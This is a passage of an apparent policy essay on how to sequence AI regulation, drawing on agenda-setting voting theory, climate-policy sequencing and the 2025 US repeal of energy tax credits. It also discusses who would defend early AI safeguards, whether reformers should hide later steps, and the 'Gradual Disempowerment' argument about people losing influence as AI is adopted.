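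All three voters prefer *z*, where they started, to *w*, where they finish. They would do better to reject everything, but voters 2 and 3 prefer *y* to *z* and would accept it in the last round, so a promise to hold out is not credible. Because the voters foresee this, they accept each step.

The proposer always gets her favourite policy under these conditions:

1. She makes every proposal.
2. For every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call such a problem manipulable.
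3. There are enough rounds. If the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, one round fewer than the number of policies is enough.
4. There is a deadline, and everyone learns of it early enough.

The second condition fails when people disagree along a single dimension, such as how strict an AI rule should be. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, the current rule is 4, the median voter wants 5 and the proposer wants 9. The median voter will accept anything up to about 6, which is as close to her ideal as 4 is. The proposer gets 6, and further rounds don't help the proposer because the median voter would reject anything stricter.

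Adding issues restores the proposer's power. When policies vary along three or more dimensions and people prefer those closest to their ideal, she can almost always manipulate the outcome. Letting her shift money between voters has the same effect, provided that no single voter has a veto, as every voter does under unanimity. With these transfers, three rounds are enough in a legislature of 99 under simple majority rule or a two-thirds requirement, and 11 are enough if 90 votes are necessary.

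Without a deadline, voters can protect themselves. Suppose the current policy is *y* and the game ends only when the proposer stops or loses a vote. Voter 2 prefers *x* to *y*, but he knows that *x* would lead to *w*, his last choice, so he and voter 3 vote against *x*. This slippery-slope opposition works because the proposer cannot end the game at *x* by running out of time, as she could if there were a known last round.

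Companies worried about further rules therefore have reason to care who controls a committee's agenda, even if a bill creates no regulator. They may also prefer a bill on one issue to a package covering audits, liability and state powers. But Congress has two chambers and the president can veto bills, so no chair in Congress has nearly as much control as the theorem assumes.

### Support before cost

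Many economists have long recommended a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for their emissions, as the cheapest way to reduce them. But it is unpopular because its costs are visible at once. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, observe that California and the European Union mostly began by supporting clean technologies instead. This support made the technologies cheaper and created businesses with an interest in stricter climate policy.

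*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a general framework for choosing early policies that remove the barriers to later ones, with Germany and California as illustrations. *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), a Legal Planet blog post by one of the researchers, names four barriers. The table gives examples of how reformers might lower each one, in climate policy and by analogy in AI.

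| Barrier to stricter policy | Early climate measure | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Subsidies that make solar panels cheaper | Publicly funded safety tests that any developer can use |
| Unequal gains and losses | Payments to households or regions that lose | Lighter duties for small developers |
| Weak institutions | An agency that measures emissions | An office that collects incident reports |
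| Fear that others will not act | Agreements with other governments | Shared standards among states or countries |

Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* calls the hoped-for result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. A growing clean-energy industry supports more ambitious policy, which helps the industry grow further. *Step-by-Step* also notes that subsidies become expensive as deployment and the interest groups behind it expand. Meckling and colleagues warn that some firms may make excessive profits, and that a country may get locked into the technologies it happened to support first.

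A group that supports one step of a reform may oppose the next. Suppose a subsidy is worth 10 a year to solar firms, and a carbon price would be worth 6 to them because it burdens their competitors. They will support a carbon price on top of the subsidy but oppose one that replaces it, since they would lose 4 a year. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if people have reason to start it but will later have reason not to finish it. *Economic reforms and political constraints* (Tommasi, 1995) examines this problem for gradual reforms.

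Germany and California are weak evidence by themselves, because both are known as leaders in climate policy. Voters who care about the climate may have caused both the early subsidies and the later rules. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, a 2022 study by Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, examines a broader group, the G20 economies and other major emitters. It finds that those with a national carbon price adopted it after almost every other type of climate policy. Countries that had adopted more policies beforehand also had stricter prices. This fits the theory, though more committed governments would probably have adopted more policies and stricter prices anyway.

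The United States is a harder test. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered large tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. No Republican in Congress voted for it, but much of the investment went to Republican-held districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting energy tax credits. In July, nearly all of them voted for a budget law that ended or shortened many of these credits. The law passed the House by 218 to 214 and the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

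The law ended the credit for buyers of new electric cars after 30 September 2025. To still receive a credit, wind and solar projects had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and battery storage lasted longer. The beneficiaries therefore had some influence, but not enough to save the whole programme. Lack of time can't fully explain why they failed to save the rest, because wind power had received a federal credit, with interruptions, since 1992.

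Bundling helps explain the result, because the same law extended tax cuts that Republicans badly wanted. A member who valued the energy credits had to give up either the credits or the tax cuts. A group strong enough to win a separate vote on its own programme may still lose when opponents attach the repeal to a larger bill. California, by contrast, extended its emissions-trading system to 2045 that September. Early support seems to help a policy survive where the governing party already favours it, but to protect it only to a limited extent when a hostile party takes control.

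### Who would defend early AI safeguards

Auditors are the most obvious group with an interest in keeping an AI safeguard, because a law that requires audits creates their market. But they would be a small group. If 20 developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, the audit industry would take in $100 million a year, about as much as the initial commitments to the super PAC Leading the Future. Auditors would also depend on the companies they inspect, and they would have only a few offices, whereas solar firms have customers and workers in thousands of towns.

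Insurers have more money and experience in politics. If developers had to carry insurance, insurers would want incident reports to help them set premiums, and might refuse to cover companies with poor safety practices. But insurers may not want this role. In late 2025, several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk may prefer to leave the market, and one that stays may oppose stricter liability because it would have to pay the claims.

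Public evaluators can build up skills and relationships that a later government is reluctant to throw away, though it may still change their purpose. The American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created to test advanced models, survived the change of president in 2025. The Commerce Department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on American competitiveness.

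The strongest defenders of an early safeguard might be AI companies. A developer that has paid for secure systems and trained staff has reason to oppose a repeal that would let competitors skip those costs. This gives reformers a reason to begin with duties that careful companies already meet. But the same developer may resist the next step, just as a solar firm may resist the end of its subsidy.

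Large companies would probably foresee much of this, unlike the students in the voting experiments. They can see that a law creates a paid profession of auditors and estimate how those auditors will lobby. Building support therefore works best with companies when the first measure also benefits them, for example by giving them a certificate that customers trust.

### Hiding the later steps

Reformers who propose a modest safeguard will find it hard to hide what they want next when their supporters write openly about strategy. The full title of *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, a report by Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), includes the words "to Ratchet Up Stringency Over Time", which opponents of climate policy can read too. AI safety groups also publish their long-term proposals, and reformers who need public support for a later step cannot deny for long that they want it.

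Secrecy also harms reformers who would stop at the first reform. In the basic model, with a β of 0.9, a constitutional monarchy is worth 70 to the elite if the reformers would leave it in place and 25 if they would go on to democracy. If the elite cannot tell the two kinds of reformers apart, it accepts the reform only when it estimates the chance that they would stop at above 5/9, or about 56 percent. Each deception the elite discovers lowers that estimate, and once it falls below the threshold, the elite refuses all reformers, including those who would stop.

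Openness also has a drawback, since it can confirm an opponent's fears. But a reformer who names the next step can also say what evidence would justify it and what would count against it. That gives opponents something to check and lets voters decide on the programme actually on offer. A hidden plan prevents both, and may fail as soon as someone leaks it.

### How long a sequence can take

Reformers who plan to move gradually assume they will still be able to take the later steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this for AI. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through ordinary, incremental adoption of AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

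Institutions serve people partly because people can vote or choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, a government could collect its revenue from AI companies and depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's losses of influence would reinforce one another. For example, firms that grow rich from AI could spend more on politics, and friendlier laws could speed up the replacement of workers. Competition would push each firm and country to continue even if most people disliked the result, and the loss of influence could become permanent.

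Citizens would keep their formal power while losing actual power. The threat-of-revolution theory describes the reverse, in which people who can temporarily threaten the state use that power to win a lasting right to vote. It is uncertain whether the vote would keep its value once the threat was gone.

One reply to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable is that people can keep formal power after they stop being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, but in many democracies they win generous pensions because they vote. AI systems that reliably followed instructions could also help citizens read bills, organize and watch officials, and a government that saw its control slipping would have reason to act. This reply weakens that claim, but it assumes that people use these tools together and in time. Pensioners also live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect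 to retire themselves, so their success may not carry over to a society where hardly anyone works.

A shorter time limit can apply even without such a general loss of influence, if AI companies become rich enough, or important enough to governments, to block stricter rules. Suppose a safeguard has an 80 percent chance of passing today, and this chance falls by 10 percentage points a year. Suppose also that a programme has three steps, each depending on the one before.

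| Plan | Chance that all three steps pass |
|---|---|
| One step every two years | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 19% |
| One step every six months | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 42% |
| All three now, as a bundle that has a 30 percent chance of passing | 30% |

The bundle is more likely to secure the last step than the slow sequence is, but not more likely than the fast one. If the bundle fails, reformers get nothing, whereas either sequence has an 80 percent chance of securing the first step. Reformers who mainly want the first step should propose it alone. Those who think only the last step will prevent serious harm should propose the steps in quick succession or all at once.

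The time limit also affects which safeguard should come first, because the most popular one may add little to reformers' ability to act later. Incident reports, skilled public evaluators and a right to inspect models could preserve that ability by making officials less dependent on companies for information. For the same reason, companies that want to keep control would resist these measures most.
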